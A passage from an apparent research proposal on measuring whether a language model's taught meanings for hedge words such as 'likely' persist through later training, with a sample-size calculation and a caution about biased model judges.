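The test should use simple automatic checks where possible. Kou and colleagues had two language models judge how often OLMo-3 revised its reasoning. One judge put the rate at 26.0% before reinforcement learning and 12.9% after, but people who labeled the same sentences found rates of 1.3% and 15.9%. A judge biased in this way could report drift in the wrong direction, so people should check samples from every version of the model.

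The number of uses needed to detect a change in marker accuracy from p₁ to p₂ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 80% to 70%, n is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 uses of the marker in each model. Each use should come from a different question, because repeated answers to the same question add less information.

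If "likely" appears in 5% of answers, collecting 290 uses takes about 5,800 questions. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 uses, or nearly 22,000 questions. Testing 20 markers also requires a stricter significance level to avoid false alarms, which raises the 290 to about 550. A test with fewer questions could cover a few common markers individually and put the rest into broad groups, but it could miss a change in one rare hedge.

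To test whether a taught scale lasts, the researchers could put the model through the kinds of training that usually come later, such as reinforcement learning on maths problems or RLHF, and repeat the measurements after each stage. If the model still interpreted "likely" as the same probability but its internal confidence when using the word had changed, it would have retained the scale but stopped following it.
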